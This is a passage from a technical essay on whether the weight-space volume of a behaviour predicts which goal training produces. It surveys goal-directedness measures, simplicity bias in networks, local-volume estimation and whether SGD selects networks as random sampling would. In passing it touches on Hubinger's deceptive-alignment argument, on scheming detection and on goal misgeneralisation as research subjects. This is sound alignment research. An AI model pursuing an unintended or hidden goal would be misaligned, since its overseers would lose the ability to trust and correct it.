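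The opposite argument, that competence leaves goals open, needs a premise about how the distribution spreads over goals. Suppose "get the coin" had a probability of 0.9 and the other 15 competent tables shared 0.01. Competence would then have a probability of 0.91, and selecting for it would take only 0.14 bits, but 99% of competent draws would go for the coin. Weak selection barely changes the distribution over goals, which may already have heavily favored one of them.

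This use works only if several goals with the same reward have comparable volumes. Predicting an unintended goal also requires that unintended goals take up most of the competence volume, and that training produces goals roughly in proportion to their volume. Hubinger and colleagues argue for part of this, reasoning that there are many more ways to succeed with a wrong objective than with the right one. That is a claim about proportions within the competent set, so measuring the size of the set cannot support it.

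### Measuring whether a policy has a goal

These calculations assume that someone can sort policies by goal. In the coin example, two of the 16 tables were easy to label with a goal, but the 14 mixed ones are harder to classify. They may have no goal, or each may perfectly pursue the goal of behaving exactly as it does, because every policy is optimal for a reward given only for following that policy. A useful definition of a goal has to exclude goals constructed this way.

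MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, works as follows:

1. Choose a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome.
2. For every average utility that some policy can achieve, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible.
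3. From these, take the policy that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the predictive accuracy of a purely random guess.

In symbols, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log π*(d | s) − log(1/n))],

where π* ranges over the policies found in step 2, the average is over what happens when the system follows π, and the sum runs over its decisions. At each decision, s is the situation, d is the choice the system makes and n is the number of options.

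Their example is a mouse that can move towards or away from some cheese. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is an 80% chance each time. The average log-probability of that prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A random guess gets log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice, and so does a mouse that always runs away, because the measure treats consistent avoidance like consistent pursuit.

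The same calculation works for the 16 competent tables in the coin game, if all ten situations are equally frequent and each is a single decision.

| Moves in the four left-hand situations | Number of tables | Score for "go right" | Score for "get the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right | 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 3 right, 1 left | 4 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 2 right, 2 left | 6 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 right, 3 left | 4 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
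| 4 left | 1 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

The measure separates the two goals clearly, but the goal shares now depend on a cutoff. If only a perfect score counts, the shares are 59% for "go right", 15% for "get the coin" and 26% for neither, as before. If a score of 0.3 is enough, the shares are 67%, 22% and 11%.

On the six training situations alone, all 16 tables score 0.69 for both goals. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the distribution of situations used to compute it. They suggest that true goals might be the ones that keep predicting behaviour when the distribution changes. They also warn that the result depends heavily on which variables the utility function may use. If the utility function may reward the system's own actions directly, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they use outcomes instead to exclude goals tailored to fit a policy.

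In CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid, an agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. MacDermott and colleagues lengthened the target region step by step from one to four and scored an optimal policy at each length. The score for the stated reward fell as the target grew. They interpret this to mean that when more policies do well on a reward, doing well on it is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation.

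However, the score stayed high when they let the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so it appeared strongly directed at those squares in particular. The abundance of competent policies had weakened the evidence that the agent was pursuing the stated reward without weakening the evidence that it was pursuing some goal.

### A score based on random policies

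Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed comparing an agent with random policies. *PreDCA*, a forum post that summarises one of her talks, gives the formula

g(π | U) = −log P(U(π′) ≥ U(π)),

where π′ is a random policy. The probability in this formula is a competence volume, with the agent's own performance as the threshold and a distribution over policies in place of one over weights. In base-2 logarithms, g is the number of bits of selection it would take to find an equally good policy by chance. A linear CartPole controller that just reaches the standard threshold, as about 3% of random ones do, scores about 5.1 bits.

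To exclude goals tailored to fit a policy, Kosoy subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function. A program that defines a balanced pole would almost certainly need more than five bits, so the CartPole controller would have a negative score. On this definition, abundance directly lowers a policy's score for having a goal.

PreDCA also gives a rule for inferring which utility function an agent has:

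P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(U(π′) ≥ U(π)).

If someone has watched a competent agent in the coin game only in the six training situations, the denominator is 0.211 for both "go right" and "get the coin". It cancels when the two goals are compared, just as the competence volume did in the odds between goal shares, so the comparison depends only on the lengths of the two descriptions.

With all ten situations, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0.69 both to the policy that always goes right and to the one that always gets the coin, each scored on its own goal. But Kosoy's formula, before any subtraction for complexity, gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the policy that goes right and log₂ 32 = 5 bits to the one that gets the coin, because random draws produce the second policy less often. Swapping the two policies' probabilities would swap these scores without changing how either policy behaves.

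How the random policies are chosen therefore matters a great deal. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a longer technical post on the theory behind the proposal, reflects this by defining an agent's intelligence relative to a baseline mixture of policies. It recommends simplicity priors, which give more weight to things with short descriptions.

A baseline of random actions can give a high score to a system that only follows a simple rule, which is a good reason to prefer a baseline of simple policies. Suppose a system makes 1,000 two-way decisions by following a rule that takes 100 bits to describe. Random actions would match all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so g is 1,000 bits for the utility function "behave exactly like this". Describing that utility function takes little more than 100 bits, so the system scores nearly 900, though it may be no more purposeful than a clock. A baseline that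 favours short programs produces the rule with a probability of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the score falls to about zero.

Kosoy's later version, introduced in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) to quantify how "agentic" any policy is, doesn't use random draws. For each pair of a utility function and an environment model, it takes the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as the policy, then subtracts the length of the pair's description. The score is the largest difference that any pair gives. A policy scores highly if its goal is much easier to describe than any way of achieving it. A possible drawback, noted in a later review of the agenda, is that some very agentic programs may score low because explicit optimisation algorithms are short. A short search procedure plus a short goal makes a short program, even if that program plans extremely well.

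Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating policies. The first picks a policy uniformly at random, and the second picks a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal for it. They score a policy by dividing its probability under the second method by its probability under the first. The score measures whether a policy looks as if it was optimised for some goal, but doesn't identify the goal.

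In the coin game, every table would score 1, because every table is equally likely to be optimal if rewards are independent in each of the ten situations. The score is informative only when one move affects which moves are possible later. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate the score in small artificial environments with ten states and four actions. The classifiers gave higher scores to policies that kept more states within reach and stayed in one place less.

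In a further test, Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions in a taxi-driving game so that it got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the altered policy about as goal-directed as the original. The researchers count this as evidence against the classifiers, though they also question the notion of incoherence the test relies on.

### How finely to divide goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. Adding a condition to a goal always gives a more specific goal, and they see no principled way, in general, to determine which of the two a system has.

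Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole, so that the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Random and optimal behaviour are then identical, and they think that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how one models the situation. Every randomly drawn policy would succeed, so the competence volume is 1. Kosoy's g is zero, and so is MacDermott and colleagues' score if the utility is the same whatever the mouse does. These scores seem right, because success at a task that nobody can fail is no evidence of a goal.

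How finely someone distinguishes goals is a more serious problem for goal shares. "Go right" could mean reaching the right-hand end, touching the wall there or simply moving right for as long as possible. If someone distinguished five such goals and divided the 59% equally among them, each would have about 12%, and "get the coin", at 15%, would have the largest share even though the policies had not changed. Which goal is most likely therefore depends on how someone lists the goals.

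Dividing policies by an outcome that matters is safer than dividing them by goal. In the coin game, 85% of the competent volume misses the coin in at least one of the four left-hand situations. That figure doesn't depend on whether the mixed tables have goals, or on how many goals "go right" contains.

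## How the volume of one particular behaviour is measured

The goal shares in the coin game with 1,024 policies came from invented probabilities for each lookup table. For small networks, researchers can measure such probabilities by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appears. For large networks, they can estimate how much of weight space behaves like a particular trained network. Neither method was designed to compare goals, but a goal's volume is a sum of the volumes of individual behaviours.

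### Why some functions are much more common than others

The parameter-function map sends many settings of a network's weights to the same function, and a function's volume is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce it. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured such volumes for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such lists, and the network can compute almost all of them.

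If every function were equally common, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. In fact some came up over and over. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸).

This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, and its probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws are too few to measure the probability of functions much rarer than one in ten billion.

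The common functions had short descriptions, as judged by how far a compression algorithm could shrink the list of answers. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) estimates the length in bits of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have. The bound applies when the map is simple to describe and sends many inputs to the same output. It proves that any strongly favoured outputs must be simple, but not that a map favours some outputs. A particular simple function can still be rare, although random draws usually give functions whose probability is close to the bound on a logarithmic scale.

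### How the design of a network changes the bias

Each simple function may be common, but there are few of them. The number of functions with a shortest description of K bits grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complex functions might still dominate by sheer number. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, examined when this happens. If a function's probability falls as 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions with complexity K is roughly

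P(K) ∝ 2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

When α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If α were 0.9, functions of 120 bits would together be about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

Mingard and colleagues found both patterns in ten-layer networks with the same seven inputs and the tanh activation function, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. When the random weights had a standard deviation of 1, P(K) was nearly flat. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions together accounted for most of the probability. The difference persisted after training on 64 of the 128 input combinations. On the other 64, the networks that started with larger weights made far more mistakes when the correct function was simple, and both kinds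 of network did badly when it was very complex.

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues tested which parts of a network cause the bias. They sampled random networks with two inputs, plotted each one's output as a greyscale image and measured its complexity by how quickly the shade varied. With ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, almost every image was simple, regardless of the network's depth or the size of its weights. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low. Adding more units to each layer made no difference.

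The bias towards simple functions is therefore a product of design choices. Teney and colleagues built a network without this bias, and its random draws looked like white noise. The network could be trained by gradient descent but was practically useless. They also drew random weights for GPT-2 a thousand times and had the untrained model generate 100 tokens each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and changing the activation function changed how repetitive they were.

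### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Counting how often a function recurs is hopeless for a language model, because no two random draws would ever behave alike. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained network instead and measure outwards:

1. Take the trained weights as an anchor and choose a sample of inputs.
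2. Count another network as behaving like the anchor if its average KL divergence from the anchor on those inputs is below 0.01 nats. KL divergence measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical.
3. Pick a random direction in weight space and find how far the weights can move that way before the divergence reaches the cutoff. This distance is the radius in that direction.
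4. Repeat for many directions and convert the radii into a volume.

With n weights, the conversion is

volume = Bₙ × E[r(u)ⁿ],

where Bₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, r(u) is the radius in direction u, and E is the average over random directions. The region is star-shaped, which means that it includes only networks that a straight line from the anchor can reach without crossing the cutoff.

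This raw volume can be infinite. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the output. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its density under the distribution used to initialize the network. The resulting volume, which they call the local volume, is a probability.

The plain estimate comes out far too small because it raises each radius to the power n. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit how far it extends, so nearly every measured radius is about 1.4. The typical estimate is therefore about (1.4/10)¹⁰⁰⁰ of the true volume, which is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. The average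 over all directions would be correct, but it depends on directions too rare ever to be sampled. For real networks, the shortfall can be millions of orders of magnitude.

Scherlis and Belrose correct for this by sampling more heavily from directions in which behaviour changes slowly. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, which stretches it towards those directions without changing volumes overall. They use r(v)ⁿ / |v|ⁿ in place of r(u)ⁿ, where v = Pu and r(v) is the radius in the direction of v. Dividing by |v|ⁿ compensates for the uneven sampling. Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which can be used to choose P. For a perfect ellipsoid, the ideal P would give the exact volume from a single direction.

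The probability that the estimate exceeds the true volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ. So in practice the estimate is a lower limit, and if two choices of P give different results, the larger one is more accurate. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that even their best estimates may be far from the true volume.

### One neighbourhood of one language model

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimated a local volume of about

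1 / 10^360,000,000.

The estimated volume is equivalent to the chance of correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row, which is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per weight. A standard uncompressed file uses only 32 bits per weight, so either the volume estimate is too low or training has moved many weights to values that the starting distribution rarely produces.

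The figure is the volume of one neighbourhood around one model, not of all language models as good as Pythia 31M. The neighbourhood excludes models that predict text equally well but give somewhat different probabilities to the next word. It also generally excludes copies of the same model with the hidden units in a different order. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible orders, all equally likely at the start of training. Including all of these copies would barely change an exponent of 360 million, but nobody knows how much volume belongs to equally good models that behave differently. The competence volume at this level of performance is at least roughly as large as the neighbourhood, and could be larger by millions of orders of magnitude.

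The volume also depends on the cutoff. In these experiments, it was roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, so allowing ten times as much divergence would increase the volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude.

Comparing two networks of the same design is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers, each with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They trained one normally and trained the other, the "poisoned" network, to also misclassify a separate set of images. The poisoned network did worse on new images and had a smaller local volume. Its volume was smaller even when measured on ordinary training images, on which both networks behaved alike. The poisoned network had the larger volume early in training, but its volume fell below the other network's after about 30,000 steps, around when the poisoned network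 began to overfit.

A network with a small volume can still generalise well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on 1%, 10% or all of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They measured how much of weight space around each network kept the error low on a small part of the data. The networks trained on more digits did better on new ones but had smaller volumes. A network can apparently have a small volume because it has learned something false or because it has learned more than the small dataset required. Fan and colleagues also found that volumes almost always shrank when they measured the same network on more data, so a volume is relative to the inputs used to measure it.

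### How quickly volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same function, offers a related measure. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider all the weights near a trained network whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the trained network's own loss. In the simplest case, for small ε, their volume is

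V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the network twice as precisely. A lower coefficient means a simpler network in this sense.

Two loss functions, each with two weights, show the difference. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the region has long arms along both axes, because the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, and λ is 1/4. Suppose both weights lie between −1 and 1, and a loss counts as low if it is below 0.0001. The disc then covers about 0.008% of the square, while the region with arms covers 19%.

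The coefficient leaves out the constant c, so two networks with the same λ can have very different volumes. Scherlis and Belrose therefore estimate the volume itself. The volumes they estimated shrank with an exponent of about n/2, the highest value λ can take, whereas measured coefficients are usually lower. They suspect the difference arises because they used KL divergence instead of training loss, or because the starting distribution limits how far flat directions can extend.

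### What it would take to measure a goal

Measuring the volume of a goal would first require inputs on which that goal and its rivals produce different behaviour. A neighbourhood measured on the original CoinRun levels could contain both agents that run to the right and agents that get the coin, whereas levels with the coin moved elsewhere would separate them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" for a change like this, which separates the intended goal from a stand-in that worked in training.

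Agents with the same goal can also behave differently. Two agents that both run right may jump at different moments, which could put them outside each other's neighbourhoods. Comparing the volume around one such agent with the volume around one coin-seeker would therefore not compare the full volumes of the two goals. Scherlis and Belrose's method could reduce this problem because it works with any measure of difference. For example, one could compare agents only by how often they end up at the coin or at the right-hand end. But this would still cover only the networks that a straight line from one anchor can reach, and nobody seems to have tried it.

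Precision is another difficulty. In the coin game with 1,024 policies, "go right" was four times as likely as "get the coin", a difference of two bits. For a network like Pythia 31M, an error of one part in a hundred million in the estimated number of bits would be 12 bits, enough to change the odds by a factor of about 4,000. Rough estimates can still be enough if two volumes differ enormously, as those of ordinary and poisoned networks do. Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume might help detect scheming, but when EleutherAI later tried using it to detect misaligned models, it performed worse than an existing method that perturbs a model's activations instead of its weights.

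The closest existing measurement is in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which extends the local learning coefficient to agents trained by reward. The agent is a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In some levels the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. During training, the mouse typically passed through three stages, and the average coefficient rose with each one.

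| What the mouse does | Average coefficient over 25 runs |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| Heads for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 |
| Goes to the cheese wherever it is | 329 |

By this measure, going to the corner is much simpler than going to the cheese. For an idealised learner that updates by a version of Bayes' rule, Elliott and colleagues derive when a simpler policy wins despite earning less. If the simpler policy has coefficient λ₁ and the better one λ₂, the learner prefers the simpler policy when

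λ₂ − λ₁ > (n / log n) × (G₁ − G₂),

where n is here the number of episodes of experience and each G is the average reward a policy misses out on. With little experience, a large difference in complexity can outweigh a small loss of reward. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) suggests that this could be a basic obstacle to alignment if the misaligned solution is the simple one.

If the cheese were always in the corner, both policies would earn full reward, and a lower coefficient would be enough to decide between them. But the coefficients in the table were measured on levels that separate the two policies. A coefficient depends on the levels used to measure it, so the gap of about 200 doesn't carry over to levels where the cheese is always in the corner. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether this kind of geometry also predicts what gradient descent selects.

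### Do simple goals have larger volumes?

The mouse experiment is some evidence that they do, and so is an experiment by Teney and colleagues. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of a handwritten digit next to a coloured band. A network could get the correct answer from either the digit or the intensity of the colour. They then used test images on which only one of the two was informative to find out which one the network had learned. Networks with a strong bias towards simple functions relied on the colour, which is much easier to read than a digit. This is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun, where running right is simpler than recognising a coin.

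But the same experiment shows that the preference depends on the network. When Teney and colleagues amplified the signals before each tanh, Gaussian or sine activation, the networks used the digit more. Too much amplification made them worse at recognising it. Predicting which goal a network will favour therefore requires knowing what is simple for that network, and the length of a goal's description in English is a poor guide to that.

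In another of their tasks, the network receives a list of whole numbers and has to say whether their sum, divided by M, leaves a remainder of at most M/2. The rule is equally short for every M. ReLU networks learned it when M was 10. When M was 7 or 4, they could answer every training example correctly but failed on new ones, because a smaller M makes the correct answer alternate more rapidly as the sum grows. The K in the bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise refers to the function's whole list of answers, not to a person's phrase for the function.

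Features whose names are similar in length can also have very different effects on a network's behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than on colour, although "red" is at least as short and simple a description as "cross".

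The bound is also hard to apply to goals because it concerns the whole policy. Any competent CoinRun agent has to time its jumps and avoid obstacles, and the choice between the coin and the right-hand end may add little to the policy's description. Even a small addition may matter, since each extra bit could halve a policy's volume, but the bound is only an upper limit and isn't precise enough to rank two policies whose descriptions differ by a few bits. This is a problem for any argument that compares goals by description length, including Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment.

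Finally, a random draw can still be likely to produce a complex function despite a bias towards simple ones. In the networks that Mingard and colleagues found to have a nearly flat P(K), each simple function was far more common than each complex one, but complex functions were numerous enough to offset this. If goals followed the same pattern, the single most likely goal could be simple even though most of the volume belonged to complicated goals that were each very unlikely.

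## Whether gradient descent selects networks as random sampling would

Even exact measurements of every goal's volume would predict the outcome of training only if training picked networks roughly in proportion to volume. r(G) is the probability that a successful training run produces goal G, divided by G's share of the competence volume. Nobody seems to have measured r(G) for any goal, but researchers have tested a similar assumption on image classifiers. They compared networks trained with gradient descent to randomly drawn networks that fit the same training examples.

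### Exact sampling, proportional selection and equal accuracy

People who say that gradient descent resembles random sampling can mean claims of very different strength. The most demanding is exact sampling, which says that the probability of finishing training with weights w is the Bayesian posterior,

P(w | S) ∝ P(w) × P(S | w),

where S is the training data, P(w) is the distribution of random weights, and P(S | w) measures how well a network with those weights fits the data. If only a perfect fit counts, this amounts to drawing weights at random and discarding every network that makes a mistake. Exact sampling would make r(G) equal to 1 for every goal.

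Proportional selection is the weaker claim that training arrives at each function roughly in proportion to the function's volume, though it may reach some of the weight settings that compute the function disproportionately often. If this holds, r(G) is still close to 1 for any goal that shows in a network's behaviour. Equal accuracy, the claim that trained and randomly drawn networks do about equally well on new examples, is weaker still and puts almost no limit on r(G).

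According to the volume hypothesis, weights that generalise fill most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. If this is true, gradient descent might find networks that generalise simply because they take up most of that volume.

Theory gives only limited support to the idea that SGD selects networks exactly as random sampling would. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analysed SGD with a constant step size. The weights move towards an optimum and then bounce around it, and with suitable settings their distribution approximates the posterior. This result applies only near one optimum, so it doesn't predict which optimum training reaches. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers the choice between optima. If the noise in SGD were constant and equally strong in every direction, then at the right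 noise level the chance of finding the weights near a given optimum would be proportional to the Bayesian evidence for that optimum, which grows with the volume of good weights around it.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, notes that the noise in real SGD is stronger in directions where the loss curves more sharply. One can therefore interpret SGD as drifting towards regions where many good solutions lie close together. SGD would then favour large volumes, but not necessarily in proportion to their size. Treating SGD as exact sampling is therefore at best an approximation, and experiments have to show how good it is.

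### How often training reaches each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested proportional selection directly. In their main experiment, they trained about a million networks from different random starting weights to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned from 10,000 images. They stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 new images. They treated two networks as computing the same function if all 100 answers agreed, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They then counted how often each function came up.

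Drawing random weights until a network happens to fit 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues approximated random sampling with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers get wider. A formula gives this distribution conditioned on the training data, and they drew a million functions from it.

The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method, and their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error on the new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other versions of gradient descent, with networks that classified clothing, and with one that classified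 film reviews.

Their explanation compares each function's volume, the size of the set of weights that compute it, with its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude between functions, the basins probably differ in a similar way. The same thing seems to happen in evolution, where the RNA structures found in nature tend to be ones that random sequences often fold into.

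If this explanation is right, the agreement should weaken when volumes are less unequal. Mingard and colleagues produced such a case by randomising 20% of the training labels, which makes it harder to find a simple function that fits the data. The average error rose to 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the Gaussian process. Functions that appeared in both samples still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. About three quarters of the training runs therefore ended at functions that never appeared in the Gaussian process sample.

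Goals may resemble this second case more than the first. In the coin game with 1,024 policies, "go right" was four times as likely as "get the coin". Agreement to within a factor of ten is impressive when volumes span hundreds of orders of magnitude, but a tenfold error could reverse a fourfold preference.

Another weakness is the reliance on Gaussian processes. They match random networks exactly only when layers are infinitely wide, and in the main experiment the method treated the two labels as numbers to approximate instead of requiring correct answers. Mingard and colleagues needed a further approximation for cross-entropy, the loss function that classifiers more often use, and the frequencies agreed less closely. They also cite other research that found larger differences between trained networks and random sampling at finite width.

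Training settings also mattered. With cross-entropy and the Adam optimiser, raising the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight change) from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Random sampling has no batch size, so its volumes can't explain the change. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. They think volume largely explains why large networks generalise at all, and they treat how to make a network generalise somewhat better as a separate question.

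### Guess-and-check with up to 32 examples

If the training set is small enough, one can draw actual networks instead of using the Gaussian process. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), which proposed the volume hypothesis. They used a version of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, with over 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeated the draw until the network correctly sorted all the training images, between 2 and 32 of them, into two classes. A network that answered at random would fit 32 images about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) draws, so this guess-and-check method can't handle much larger training sets.

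A LeNet of this size can classify all the training images correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks found by guess-and-check did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models. Chiang and colleagues concluded that volume alone can make a network generalise when data are scarce.

However, they compared only networks with similar losses. A classifier's loss depends on how confident its answers are, so scaling up the weights of a network that already answers correctly can lower its loss. They therefore normalised the weights of each layer, recomputed the loss, and sorted the networks into bins by loss. They acknowledge in their presentation slides that SGD would do far better without this sorting, because guess-and-check mostly finds networks with higher losses.

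Sorting networks by normalised loss is reasonable for testing whether networks with the same loss generalise equally well. But for predicting which network training will produce, it hides part of the difference between gradient descent and a random draw, because one way they can differ is that gradient descent favours low normalised loss.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that the starting weights had also hurt SGD's performance. Chiang and colleagues used starting weights between −1 and 1, which make LeNet's outputs large. As a result, once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is tiny, the gradients shrink, and training practically stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with SGD on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and found 2,000 more by guess-and-check. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, SGD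 averaged 83.6% on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard starting distribution that keeps the outputs smaller, SGD reached 96.3%.

Guess-and-check did not improve after the change, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number rescales the outputs without changing which one is larger, so the classification stays the same. The typical network that fits the 16 images thus makes more than four times as many errors as the typical trained one.

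Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, which already fit the training images perfectly. Further training improved almost all of them, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary starting weights. Gradient descent kept moving through the networks that fit the training images perfectly, towards ones that separate the two classes by a wider margin.

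Making the networks wider improved SGD but had little effect on guess-and-check or on the probability of drawing a network that fits the data. Adding layers consistently made guess-and-check worse and made SGD either worse or no better. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They limit the conclusion about depth to small training sets like theirs, which had at most 32 images.

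### Counting networks by training and test accuracy

To study larger training sets, researchers borrowed a method from physics for estimating how many arrangements of a system's particles have a given energy. The logarithm of that number is an entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, treated the weights as the particles and estimated how much of weight space has a given training loss and test accuracy. On a small task with points arranged in spirals, most of the volume at very low training loss belonged to networks with very high test accuracy.

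*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to four different tasks. At low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume generally did at least as well on new data as those that SGD found, and often better. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough. These results support the volume hypothesis, but Peleg and Hein's results count against it.

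Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict, and they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Their networks had from 75,958 to 151,862 weights, each either +1 or −1, so the smallest had 2^75,958 possible weight settings. For each training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, they estimated g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with both accuracies.

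Random draws would never find the rare settings that classify all 600 images correctly. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which walks through weight space and corrects for how common each pair of accuracies is:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the accuracies A′ and Q′ of the new network.
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise stay put.
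4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and record a visit.
5. When the visits are spread almost evenly over the pairs, replace f with its square root and start a new count. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

Suppose the current estimates make one pair 100 times as common as another. The walk always accepts a move from the common pair to the rare one, but accepts the reverse move only 1 time in 100. If the estimates are wrong, the walk visits some pairs too often, and step 4 raises their estimates until the walk visits them less. Once the visits stay even, the estimates are in the right proportions.

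Pakman and colleagues ran several such walks in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the longest calculation took 645 hours. The walks covered only the six highest training accuracies and a range of test accuracies about ten percentage points wide.

Their estimate for random sampling is the test accuracy at which g peaks among networks that classify every training image correctly. Because g falls steeply on both sides of the peak, a network drawn at random from this group would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that estimate. They also trained the same networks with a version of gradient descent adapted to binary weights, using either all the training images at every step (full-batch) or small random batches (SGD). The networks sorted images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes. Each cell below gives the test accuracy in per cent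 for random sampling, full-batch gradient descent and SGD, in that order.

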